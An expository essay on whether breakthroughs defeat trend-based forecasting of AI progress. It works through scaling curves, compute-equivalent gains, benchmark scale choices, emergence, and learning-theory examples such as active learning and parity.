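# Can intelligence be modelled mathematically if breakthroughs change the curve?

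## The argument that breakthroughs defeat extrapolation

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence often extrapolate. They fit a curve to measurements of past AI systems and extend it beyond the data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes how the research organisations Epoch AI and METR do this with training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), benchmark scores and the efficiency of algorithms. An old objection is that such curves cannot be trusted for long, because progress in AI also comes from new ideas, and a new idea can put progress on a different curve. Some people go further and conclude that intelligence cannot be modelled mathematically at all.

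### A worked case from competition mathematics

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions and tested language models on them. Four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, solved 5.4, 6.2, 6.4 and 6.9 per cent. They had 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 billion weights, which are the numbers a neural network adjusts during training. Against the logarithm of size, the scores lie close to a straight line. Through the smallest and the largest model it runs

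score = 5.4 + 1.28 · log₁₀(N / 10⁸)

where N is the number of weights. Each tenfold growth in size buys about 1.3 percentage points, and the two models in between miss the line by about 0.2 points at most. On this trend a score of 40 per cent, roughly what a computer science doctoral student with no great liking for mathematics achieved, takes about 10³⁵ weights. Hendrycks and colleagues called that impractical and wrote that large gains would need new algorithms.

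The next year Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, reported results for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. PaLM scored 8.8 per cent, where the 2021 trend line gives 10.2 for a model of that size. This match somewhat overstates the line's accuracy, since GPT-2 had received special mathematical training while PaLM saw only four worked examples in its prompt. The smaller PaLM models (8 and 62 billion weights) also fell well below the line, scoring 1.5 and 4.4 per cent where it gives 7.9 and 9.0. Still, an ordinary model 360 times larger than the biggest GPT-2 had gained very little, much as the 2021 trend implied.

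The same researchers then trained PaLM further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, cleaned so that the formulas stayed intact. The resulting model, Minerva, scored 33.6 per cent while being no bigger than PaLM. When the researchers sampled 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, the score rose to 50.3 per cent. The old line does not reach 33.6 per cent until about 10³⁰ weights, or 50.3 per cent until about 10⁴³. Even the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion weights, scored 14.1 per cent. An earlier finding made this improvement harder to predict. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues had found that models did worse when they wrote out their steps before answering, and Minerva writes out its steps.

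The line described tolerably well how size alone affects an ordinary language model's score, but its estimate of what a machine would need to score 40 per cent was wrong by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Hendrycks and colleagues had offered their figure as what would follow if the trend continued, not as a guide to what would be required, and they argued that someone needed to break the trend.

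### Forms, parameters and axes

A performance curve relates performance to something that grows, such as data, computation, effort or time. Its functional form is the type of equation it follows. Its parameters are the numbers inside the equation, which one estimates from data. In the line above, the form is "linear in the logarithm of size" and the parameters are 5.4 and 1.28. (Researchers commonly call a network's weights its parameters as well, which is correct but confusing in this setting.) Four forms cover most of what forecasters use:

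| Form | Equation | Appearance on logarithmic axes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + b·x | With a logarithmic vertical axis, a rising line bends over and keeps getting flatter |
| Exponential | y = A·e^(k·x) | Straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic; k sets the slope |
| Power law | y = A·x^(−α) | Straight when both axes are logarithmic; the exponent α sets the slope |
| Logistic | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))) | With a logarithmic vertical axis, straight at first, then level at the ceiling L |

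Data can determine a curve's parameters quite well without determining its form. When x is far below the midpoint x₀, the 1 in the logistic equation's denominator is negligible, and the equation is approximately L·e^(k(x − x₀)), an exponential. Measurements from that early stretch therefore fit both forms about equally well, even though the exponential keeps growing and the logistic curve levels off at L. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) raises this problem for AI by comparing S-shaped curves with an exponential that METR had fitted to AI capability. The forecasts diverge after the data end.

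It also matters whether the curve is plotted against resources or time. A curve over resources shows how performance improves with more model size, data or compute while the method stays roughly the same. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, describes the performance of recent systems as following approximate power laws in all three. A curve over time shows what the whole field achieved by a given date, by any method. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale, finds that the best models gained 0.55 units a year (about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5), and extends the trend to a score of around 4.4 in October 2028.

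A little algebra connects the two. Suppose error falls with compute C as E = A·C^(−α), and suppose compute grows by a factor g every year, so that C = C₀·g^t. Substitution gives

E = A·C₀^(−α) · g^(−αt)

which is an exponential decline in t. So a power law over compute turns into an exponential over time, and its rate now depends on budgets and chip factories as much as on anything about learning.

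A curve over time already includes the effects of past inventions, while a curve over resources mostly does not. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of about 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from better algorithms, and round the product down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for how well the algorithms use it. The factor of 3 comes from new methods. Minerva departed from the GPT-2 line in a single jump, but whether it also breaks a curve over time depends on how often jumps of that size were already happening.

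### Four premises

The objection depends heavily on the word "insight". In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, an essay from his debate with the economist Robin Hanson over how abruptly AI might advance, Yudkowsky (2008) defined an insight as a chunk of knowledge that "decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems". His example is calculus, which makes it easy to solve a great many problems that would otherwise each need their own trick. The definition is useful here because the horizontal axis of a performance curve is very often a cost. A fix that helps with only one problem doesn't count as an insight. The idea behind Minerva modestly qualifies, because the same extra training raised scores on undergraduate science problems from 7.1 to 17.6 per cent.

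With the term fixed, the argument has four premises:

1. Progress in AI depends partly on insights.
2. Some insights change the functional form of a performance curve, and not only its parameters.
3. A fitted curve carries information only about the process that produced its data.
4. Nobody can read the timing and effect of future insights from past data.

Progress that depends on insights is usually contrasted with what Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call "grind", meaning hard work and resources applied with confidence that they will be enough. Their model example is Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, in which the efforts of a great many engineers average out. They observe that most AI forecasts built on Moore's law rest on the assumption that grind will be enough for AI too. They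 regard the distinction as one of degree, and the premise requires only that progress depend partly on insights. Even Genewein and colleagues, who treat more compute as a possible route to superintelligence, note that brute-force search with more compute fails in practically every serious domain, including chess, and that the gains come from searching more cleverly.

The claim that a breakthrough changes the curve's functional form is harder to establish. Suppose an old method's error falls as 1/x and a new one's falls as e^(−x). At x = 10 the errors are 0.1 and about 0.00005, and changing the old curve's exponent cannot turn it into the new one. The results on the mathematics benchmark are less clear. Minerva's three sizes scored 14.1, 27.6 and 33.6 per cent, and the largest had seen much less of the technical text than the other two, so the points could fit a steeper line of the old type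 or some other shape. A forecast can evidently fail without a proven change of form. Some cases are also borderline, such as a power law whose exponent changes while its equation stays the same.

Whether a change counts as a change of form also depends on which equation one writes down. Yudkowsky retells the story of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. While k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, stayed below 1, the neutron count climbed after each adjustment and then levelled off. In the first critical run k was 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes. The chart recorder showed one kind of curve giving way to another, but Fermi, who had calculated that the pile would go critical between layers 56 and 57, could describe the change as a slight increase in one parameter.

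Statisticians will recognise the premise about fitted curves, and economists have a similar idea in the Lucas critique, that relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another. In *Principles and risks of forecasting*, Nau separates the risk of misestimating a model's parameters from the risk of choosing the wrong model. The first has a standard error, and more data can reduce it. The second is usually more serious and has no standard error, because calculating one assumes the model is correct. Nau gives the example of a forecast of American housing starts, with 95 per cent limits, based on monthly data from 1991 to 2005. It tracked the first five months of 2006 well, then failed to predict the market's collapse. He adds that data going back to 1959 would have shown earlier slumps. Crashes had been part of the process all along, but the fifteen-year window was too short to include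 a comparable one.

That last point makes the phrase "the process that produced its data" ambiguous. If the process is the training of one kind of model, a new method lies outside it and the old curve can't be used to predict what follows. If the process is a research field that keeps producing new methods, the next method may be part of it. The textbook chapter *What can be forecast?* notes that forecasts usually assume the environment will keep changing in the same way, not that it will stay fixed. Armstrong and colleagues propose a rough check on that assumption, which involves imagining that history had gone a little differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. Moore's law does well on this check. Hanson's timeline of past economic revolutions, which he used to date the next one, does badly because an ice sheet or a shortage of coal could have shifted the dates.

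Another argument is that future insights can't be predicted. Yudkowsky argues that discoveries are all different, so they lack a "common currency" in which to count how many it takes to produce another. Insights can lead to further insights, but no one can repeat Newton's invention of calculus to get one twice as powerful. He allows that an observer taking a broad enough view might estimate an average rate at which improvements trigger more improvements. Genewein and colleagues call forecasts beyond a paradigm shift "quite vacuous". They consider four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence and find that only scaling has past data to fit.

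Armstrong and colleagues asked in 2014 how anyone would predict when the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, would be proved. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that it was proved in November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, announced a computer-checkable proof. It seems unlikely that anyone could have predicted the date from a record of earlier work on the problem. A record of how fast AI was improving at mathematics might have worked somewhat better, and to the extent that it would have, the example gives less support than it did in 2014 to the claim that breakthroughs defeat extrapolation.

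### Three conclusions

The mildest conclusion is that a fitted trend can fail. This requires the dependence on insights (premise 1), the limited reach of a fitted curve (premise 3), and only a weaker version of premise 2, that some insights change the curve's form or parameters. It does not require premise 4, because the old trend would fail at the next breakthrough even if a forecaster knew the date in advance.

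A much stronger conclusion is that no trend-based forecast of AI deserves confidence. This requires all four premises, several of them in a strong form. Changes of form must be frequent or large enough to matter within the forecast period. Fitted curves must have limited reach even when they track progress over time, where the data include past inventions. And insights must be unpredictable even in their average rate and typical size, since a forecaster who knows those can still make a forecast with wider error bars.

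Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, comes close to this position. He points to a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, that doesn't include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics. Anyone extrapolating from that table would have missed most of what mattered nine years later. But Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For other tasks he still recommends forecasting, but from estimates of their difficulty based on the resources the human brain uses.

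The strongest conclusion is that intelligence cannot be modelled mathematically. This does not follow from the four premises, even if all of them are accepted in their strongest form, because they are about progress in AI and the conclusion is about intelligence itself. The argument needs a fifth premise, such as that if nobody can extrapolate a thing's growth from past data, then that thing cannot be modelled mathematically. People who draw the conclusion from breakthroughs seldom state this premise.

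Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, defend a very similar claim on other grounds. They hold that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that would let them run on a computer. Their argument doesn't involve breakthroughs or fitted curves, so it neither supports the four premises nor depends on them.

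## What it means for mathematical behaviour to change

A new method can change a performance curve in four ways, but only one is strictly a change of functional form, which the argument's second premise requires.

The simplest change is a constant multiplier. The new method reaches each level of performance with the same fraction of the old method's compute, say a third, whether the training run is small or large. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve shifts left and keeps its shape. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay on how much extra compute AI needs for modest gains in quality, describes recent algorithmic progress this way. Each year's refinements lower the necessary compute, but quality still responds to extra compute as weakly as before. The essay compares this to lowering the constant in front of an exponential running time, which computer scientists don't regard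 as great progress.

A new exponent has a larger effect because the advantage widens as compute grows. If error used to fall as C^(−0.08), where C is compute, and now falls as C^(−0.10), the equation keeps the same form but its line on logarithmic axes is steeper. A new functional form replaces the equation itself, as in the earlier example where 1/x gave way to e^(−x).

The remaining possibility is a new input, which the old curve held fixed or left out. Minerva's gain from sampling many solutions instead of one is an example, since a curve over model size has no axis for the number of samples. OpenAI's o1 model showed the same thing more systematically in 2024. In OpenAI's chart, reproduced in the Forethought essay, accuracy on competition mathematics rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute and, separately, with the logarithm of the compute used while answering. An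 old curve over training compute is then one slice through a surface, with answering compute held fixed. Cunningham (2026), in *Metrics of Agent Ability*, lists two common shapes for the answering curve, linear in the logarithm of spending and power law, and allows that there may be no consistent relationship. Forethought noted in November 2026 that some models keep improving as answering compute rises far beyond the most they used per task in training.

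### The compute-equivalent gain as a function

A single number can describe a constant multiplier but not the other changes, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C). The new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the performance of a model trained by the old method with compute C.

For two power laws the function is easy to derive. Let the old error be A·C^(−a) and the new one B·C^(−b), with a < b, and let the two be equal at some compute C₀. Equality there means that B/A = C₀^(b−a). Now write C′ for the compute with which the new method matches the old method at C:

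B·C′^(−b) = A·C^(−a)

C′ = C₀ · (C/C₀)^(a/b)

f(C) = C/C′ = (C/C₀)^(1 − a/b)

So the gain grows as C^(1−a/b). With a = 0.08 and b = 0.10 the power is 0.2, and at a million times C₀ the gain is 10^1.2, or about 16. The new method needs roughly 63,000 times C₀ where the old one needs a million. (C is the old method's compute here. Matching a new-method model trained with a million times C₀ would take about 32 times as much old-method compute, so a bare multiplier means little without its reference point.)

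Below C₀ the gain is less than 1. At a thousandth of C₀ it is 0.25, so the method that is better above C₀ needs four times as much compute as the other. A laboratory that tried it only on that budget would probably drop it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility for real algorithms. The reverse also seems to happen. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a claim that filtering training data helps small training runs and hurts sufficiently large ones.

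The table shows how the gain behaves for one example of each of the first three changes. In the last row, the curves are 1/x and e^(1−x), where x = C/C₀, so that they also meet at C₀.

| Change | Gain at C₀ | At 1,000 × C₀ | At 1,000,000 × C₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant multiplier of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exponent from 0.08 to 0.10 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Form from 1/x to e^(1−x) | 1 | about 126 | about 67,500 |

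A new input has no row in the table because the gain depends on how much of the input one uses. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer, helped as much as increasing training compute about tenfold, but at a substantially higher cost per answer.

Some changes of form are less dramatic. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study from DeepMind corrected an earlier recipe, by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, for dividing compute between model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues worked out what each recipe yields if the Chinchilla equation for a model's error is right. After subtracting the error that no model can eliminate, the remaining error follows a single power law under the corrected recipe and a sum of two power laws under the old one. The gain from switching first shrinks and then grows, so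 the change is neither a constant multiplier nor a new exponent. Yet the gain stays below tenfold over much of the range that developers use. A forecaster needs to know how fast f grows within the forecast period, and the type of equation is a poor guide to that.

Sometimes f is undefined. If the new method levels off below the old method's performance, no amount of compute lets it catch up. If the old method levels off, the new one can reach scores that the old one cannot reach with any amount of compute. Cunningham sees some reason to believe that the second case is typical of spending on answers, where newer models reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any level of spending. A simple shift of the curve to the left does not describe this kind of progress.

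A gain that grows with compute also affects curves over time. If training budgets quadruple every year, the exponent change in the table produces a gain that grows by a factor of 4^0.2, or about 32 per cent, every year, even without any new ideas after the first. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the same series of models can therefore show exponential progress against one reference method and none against another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case of this dependence, a model in which capability is the product of algorithm quality and training compute, but only while compute exceeds quality. If compute stops growing at T, capability stalls at T², however good the algorithms become. The paper also gives a less pessimistic reading, which is that researchers may have found methods that favour large training runs because budgets kept rising, and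 might have found different ones with a fixed budget.

### Scales that give only an order

The compute-equivalent gain compares two curves horizontally, along the compute axis, which has a real unit. Statements about a curve's shape also depend on the vertical axis, and in AI it is often unclear whether equal distances on that axis represent equal progress. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, note that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models correctly, without requiring the distances between scores to mean anything. For example, accuracies of 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent look like shrinking gains, but counted in "nines of reliability" they are 1, 2 and 3, which is steady progress on a scale with no ceiling.

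If a scale gives only an order, any strictly increasing function of the score is as good a measure as the score itself. Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line, and applying a curve's inverse to the vertical axis does the same for any strictly increasing curve. So an apparent change from linear to exponential progress may reflect only the choice of scale. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, warns that slopes, inflection points and extrapolated trends in benchmark scores are meaningless unless the scores have natural units, which most lack.

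Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, puts two well-known graphs side by side. Epoch AI's capabilities index climbs along a shallow line, while METR's time horizon (the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes half the time) sweeps upwards exponentially. Lewis calls them "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, even supplies an approximate conversion:

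time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

A gain of 0.55 capability units a year therefore means that time horizon grows 7.6-fold each year. The choice between the two scales affects how large an advance appears. Lewis observes that if capability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything that came before Opus 4.5.

The Rosetta Stone scale gives more than the order of models' capabilities only because it assumes that a model's score on any benchmark is a logistic function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Under that assumption, the data fix the scale except for its zero and its unit, and changing those keeps a straight line straight. Lewis objects that everything beyond the order comes from the assumed logistic curve, that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well, and that only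 the order remains if benchmarks may have differently shaped curves. Lewis still thinks the choice of curve matters rather little in practice, since the broad picture would look much the same.

The compute-equivalent gain survives any such rescaling. Let P(C) be the old method's performance and Q(C) the new one's, so that by definition

Q(C/f(C)) = P(C)

The equation still holds with the same f if we apply a strictly increasing function g to both sides, because g keeps equal levels equal and different levels different. The individual exponents can change. Squaring the error in the earlier example turns 0.08 and 0.10 into 0.16 and 0.20, but their ratio stays the same, and f depends only on that ratio and C₀. An advantage that grows with scale can therefore be a property of the two methods, even where the labels "linear" and "exponential" depend on the scoring rule.

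This protection fails at a benchmark's floor or ceiling, where different abilities get the same score and the gain cannot be recovered. It also fails when a second benchmark ranks the models differently, because the second is then not a rescaling of the first and will generally give a different f.

### Jumps that look like a change of form

In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Some of their examples looked like sudden jumps. A year later Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps were mostly a mirage. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) recounts that the jumps in GPT models' arithmetic disappeared when Schaeffer's team measured how far each answer was from the right one instead of counting only fully correct answers. Schaeffer's team also created jumps in vision models by choosing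 a suitable metric.

Suppose an answer consists of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and earns credit only if all 20 are right. If each token is wrong with probability e, independently, the expected score is (1 − e)^20. If e halves repeatedly, from 40 per cent to 20, 10, 5 and 2.5, the score rises from practically zero to about 1, 12, 36 and 60 per cent. The first halving adds only about one percentage point, and the later, larger gains look like a breakthrough.

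Fogelson and colleagues later joined this argument to the scaling law for a model's error. If the error per token falls as A·C^(−α) and an answer has T tokens, then

accuracy = exp(−T·A·C^(−α))

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is an S-shaped curve, the same shape earlier researchers found when they fitted benchmark scores. A steep benchmark curve is therefore compatible with an underlying smooth power law. The derivation treats tokens as independent, which is an idealisation, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin rightly add that the mirage result doesn't refute every claim of emergence. The all-or-nothing score is also sometimes the right one to use, since a single false step invalidates a proof. In the idealised case, though, accuracy is a rescaling of the error per token, and f is the same on both.

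Delayed generalisation, or "grokking", which Power and colleagues described in 2022, is a real jump and not a product of the scoring. A small network memorises its training examples but fails on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, it rather abruptly starts to get the new ones right, with no change to the architecture, data or training procedure. A forecast fitted to the long flat stretch would have been wrong even though no new idea was involved, so a failed extrapolation is not by itself evidence of a breakthrough. Fogelson and colleagues, who cite this work, treat such transitions as steep but smooth parts of one curve.

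One can check for both lookalikes by running the old method further, or scoring it differently, to see whether it also jumps. A method compared with itself has a compute-equivalent gain of exactly 1 at every scale, however abrupt its curve is.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the dispute to separate two versions of the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that AI's cognitive ability grows with compute. The weak version holds that error on unseen data falls as a power law of compute. That is testable, because a curve that flattened out would refute it. The strong version holds that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. They consider it unfalsifiable as it stands, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when, and because researchers lack good measures of such abilities. They also find the weak version uninteresting on its own, because people care about error mainly as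 a sign of ability.

The objection to extrapolation must also be testable. "Some breakthrough will change the curve" is compatible with any result. A testable version would predict that one method's gain over another will grow at least tenfold between two specified budgets, which doesn't depend on how the vertical axis is drawn.

### Every change of form is a change of parameter somewhere

A mathematician may object that the distinction between form and parameter is empty. Consider the family

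E = (1 + q·x)^(−1/q)

The function (1 + qx)^(−1/q) equals 1/(1 + x) at q = 1, which for large x is practically the power law 1/x. As q approaches 0, it becomes e^(−x). So changing q alone turns a power law into an exponential. A single parameter can connect any two curves in this way, because we can take a weighted average of them and treat the weight as the parameter.

The objection is correct, but it helps a forecaster only if the family was chosen in advance. Before the breakthrough, all the data come from a system with q = 1, so a good fit will return a value near 1 with a small error and no sign that q is about to change. Someone who adds q to the equation afterwards can fit what happened, but with enough freedom to add parameters, they could have fitted almost any other outcome. A forecaster who chooses the family beforehand commits to a list of possible changes, has a parameter to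 watch for drift, and can assign probabilities to its future values. Fermi had his reactor's equation in advance and also knew how each added layer would change k, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what changes q.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) shows that even a family of equations chosen beforehand can mislead. The study fitted historical models with equations whose scaling exponents could drift from year to year. The estimated drift was very small, at rates of around 0.001 to 0.01, and an equation that allowed only this kind of progress predicted about as poorly as equations with no algorithmic progress. The researchers judged the effect negligible and left it out of their main model. Gundlach and colleagues later ran controlled experiments and found evidence that one major change of architecture did alter the exponent. A gradual yearly drift may describe a single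 jump badly. If so, the equations included the right parameter but let it change in the wrong way.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* faces the same choice with a simpler equation:

capability = k·log(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises for a given proportional increase in compute, and b (now an intercept, not an exponent) is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb, the compute needed for any given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k) at every scale, so the gain is a constant multiplier. If instead k rises from k₁ to k₂, the earlier algebra gives a gain of (F/F₀)^(1 − k₁/k₂), where F₀ is the compute at which the two lines cross, so a change in k acts like a new exponent.

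The paper models all progress as change in b. It estimates k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each family trained with a single recipe, and gets an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The uncertainty range runs from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction, mostly because k is so uncertain. The three families, with four models each, gave estimates of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and the researchers could not explain the low value.

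They acknowledge that k may change too, in which case compute requirements might fall faster at 10²⁵ operations than at 10²¹. They could not test this because their data had too few frontier models at widely different scales. A rise in k from 0.12 to 0.20 would mean a gain of about 250 at a million times F₀.

The equation has no symbol for compute used while answering. Reasoning models introduced this input in late 2024, and they are probably why a trend extended from September 2024 came out slightly too low over the following year. In the equation, the new input's effect looks like an ordinary rise in b.

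## Learning problems in which one idea changes the learning curve

The results on competition mathematics could not show whether Minerva had changed a curve's form or only its parameters. In some simpler learning problems, theorists can prove which of the two a new method changes. The learning curve in these problems shows how often a learned rule is wrong after n training examples. Theorists can derive this curve for both the old method and the new one, and sometimes a curve that no method can beat.

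### Finding a threshold

Suppose every point between 0 and 1 has the label 0 if it is below an unknown threshold w, and 1 otherwise. A learner has to estimate w accurately enough to label new points drawn uniformly at random.

If the training examples are also drawn at random, their labels show only that the threshold w lies between the rightmost 0 and the leftmost 1. With n examples, neighbouring points are about 1/n apart, so a guess inside that gap mislabels a stretch of roughly that length. Error therefore falls as about 1/n, so reaching an error of one in a million takes about a million labels.

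In active learning, the points come without labels and the learner chooses which labels to pay for. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, starts from the standard solution, binary search. The learner requests the label of the middle point. A 0 means that w lies to the right and a 1 means that it lies to the left, so each label halves the remaining interval. After n labels the error is at most 2^(−n), and since 2^20 is 1,048,576, about 20 labels do the work of a million. The gain function defined earlier, with labels in place of compute, is

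f(n) = n / log₂ n

which is about 100 at a thousand labels and 50,000 at a million. Going from 1/n to 2^(−n) is a change of form in the strict sense.

The improvement is only in the number of labels needed. Binary search still needs a pool with a point close to w, and Dasgupta puts the size of that pool at the order of 1/ε for an error of ε, the same as before. Error still falls as 1/n in the number of points collected. *Activized Learning* (2011) states that log₂(m) + 1 requested labels achieve what a given method achieves with m randomly chosen ones.

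*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) traces exponential curves to processes in which every step removes a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty, as each label in a binary search does. Most random labels remove none, because they land outside the gap around w, where the label is already known. The thousandth has about a 1 in 500 chance of landing inside the gap. According to the paper, power laws often come from a long tail of rare situations that a learner has to meet one at a time. If the k-th most common situation occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+β)), error falls as n^(−α) with α = β/(1+β), so β = 1 gives an error proportional to 1/√n.

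### Where choosing the labels stops helping

Dasgupta's main point is that binary search is a favourable case. In a slightly different task, the label is 1 inside some unknown interval and 0 everywhere else. If the line is divided into 1/ε pieces, each with probability ε, and the interval is one of these pieces, a label of 0 eliminates only one piece. Whatever strategy the learner uses, it has to check about half of the pieces to have an even chance of finding the right one. When ε is one in a thousand, that takes about 500 labels, whereas finding a threshold would take ten.

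A long interval is much easier to learn. If it covers a tenth of the line, about ten random labels will find a point inside it, and two binary searches can then locate the ends. Reaching an error of one in a million takes roughly 50 labels in total. The same learner, with the same set of possible rules, can therefore have either kind of learning curve, depending on the interval's length, which it doesn't know at the start.

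A different kind of question removes the difficulty. In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016), the learner can propose a set of rules and ask for an example that all of them mislabel. If it proposes only the rule "every label is 0", a single counterexample gives it a point inside the interval, however short. The paper finds that for intervals such questions can be exponentially more powerful than requests for labels.

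Noise limits active learning more generally. Suppose that even the best available rule is wrong on a fraction η of cases, and the learner must come within ε of that error rate. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) cites a result by Kääriäinen that for any set of rules there is a data source on which every active learner needs at least about η²/ε² labels. The paper strengthens this bound to about dη²/ε², where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a set of rules is. Labelling randomly chosen cases achieves the same accuracy with about dη/ε² labels. On such a source, choosing which cases to label therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of at most about 1/η.

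If η is 10 per cent, ε is 0.1 per cent and we ignore d and constant factors, the comparison is 10,000 labels against 100,000. This ratio of ten stays the same as the target becomes stricter, whereas without noise the comparison was ten labels against a thousand and the ratio kept growing. With noise, the excess error on both curves falls as the inverse square root of the number of labels, so the curves now differ by a constant factor rather than in form.

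The lower bound relies on data in which some labels are nearly coin tosses. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains that telling a coin with a ½ + ε chance of heads from one with a ½ − ε chance takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, and that being free to choose which coin to toss doesn't reduce this number. But if each label's chance of being wrong stays clearly below one half, active learning needs about as many labels as it does without noise, up to constant and logarithmic factors, according to *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011). *Interactive Machine Learning* also reports that the exponential saving returns in general if the learner may abstain, because it can then skip the labels that are nearly coin tosses.

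### Learning a parity function

A parity function takes a string of n bits and returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain secret positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are the first and the fourth, the string 1011 gives 0 and the string 0011 gives 1. The learner sees random strings labelled with the function's output. There are 2^n possible sets of secret positions.

A statistical-query learner looks for correlations, such as whether the fourth bit tends to be 1 when the label is 1. It can ask only for averages of this kind, and it gets each answer to within some tolerance τ. It fails on parity because any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings. A guess that is wrong about one position is therefore no more correlated with the correct function than a guess that is wrong about all of them, so correlations don't show the learner whether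 it is getting closer.

If the labels are written as +1 and −1, the squared correlations between any one query and all 2^n parity functions add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² of those functions can therefore have a correlation above the tolerance τ. For every other secret, "no correlation" is an acceptable answer, so each query eliminates at most 1/τ² secrets. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million of about 10³⁰ secrets, and the learner may need about 10²⁴ queries.

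Most neural networks learn from gradients, which are also averages over examples. *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum essay, gives a simple proof that gradient-based learners cannot learn parity in polynomial time. Such results apply to gradients averaged over many examples, with limited precision. The essay's author has met people who know of the result but have heard that some new architecture seems to solve the problem. The author takes this as a sign of how much trust machine-learning researchers place in proofs.

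Parity becomes easy to learn when each example is read as an equation. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the label is the sum of the bits in the secret positions, so every example is a linear equation in n unknowns. Slightly more than n random examples are usually enough to determine the secret, and Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations together until one unknown is left, finds it. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives the time for m equations in d unknowns as proportional to md², which for parity is about n³, or about a million steps for 100 bits. Using each example exactly, instead of only averages, therefore reduces the growth in running time from exponential to cubic in n.

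Gaussian elimination has a strange learning curve of its own. After k independent equations, the learner can work out the label of a new string only if that string is a sum of strings it has already seen, which happens with probability 2^(k−n). Otherwise it has to toss a coin. Its error is

½ · (1 − 2^(k−n))

With 100 bits, the error is 49.95 per cent after 90 equations, 37.5 per cent after 98, 25 per cent after 99 and zero after 100. Anyone who extrapolated from the first 90 points would predict that the method never learns. As with grokking, the sudden drop happens within a single method, without a new idea.

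### What noise does to the shortcut

Now suppose each label is wrong with probability p. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) describes this problem as finding the unknown bits from linear equations that are each true with probability 1 − p. A search through all 2^n secrets can still find the right one from a number of examples proportional to n. But elimination adds equations together, so errors accumulate. A sum of k labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2p)^k, which is 50.0007 per cent when p is 10 per cent and k is 50. Waiting for a batch without errors is also impractical, because the probability that 1,000 equations are all correct is about 2 in 10⁴⁶.

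Of the algorithms listed in *Practically Solving LPN in High Noise Regimes Faster* (2023), the one by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman is asymptotically the fastest for a constant rate of noise. It adds together only small groups of equations, chosen so that most of the unknowns cancel, and it needs about 2^(O(n/log n)) steps and as many examples. That is fewer than 2^n steps but far more than n³. The arrangement of the errors also matters. If labels come in groups of ten and at most three in each group are wrong, a polynomial-time algorithm can recover the secret.

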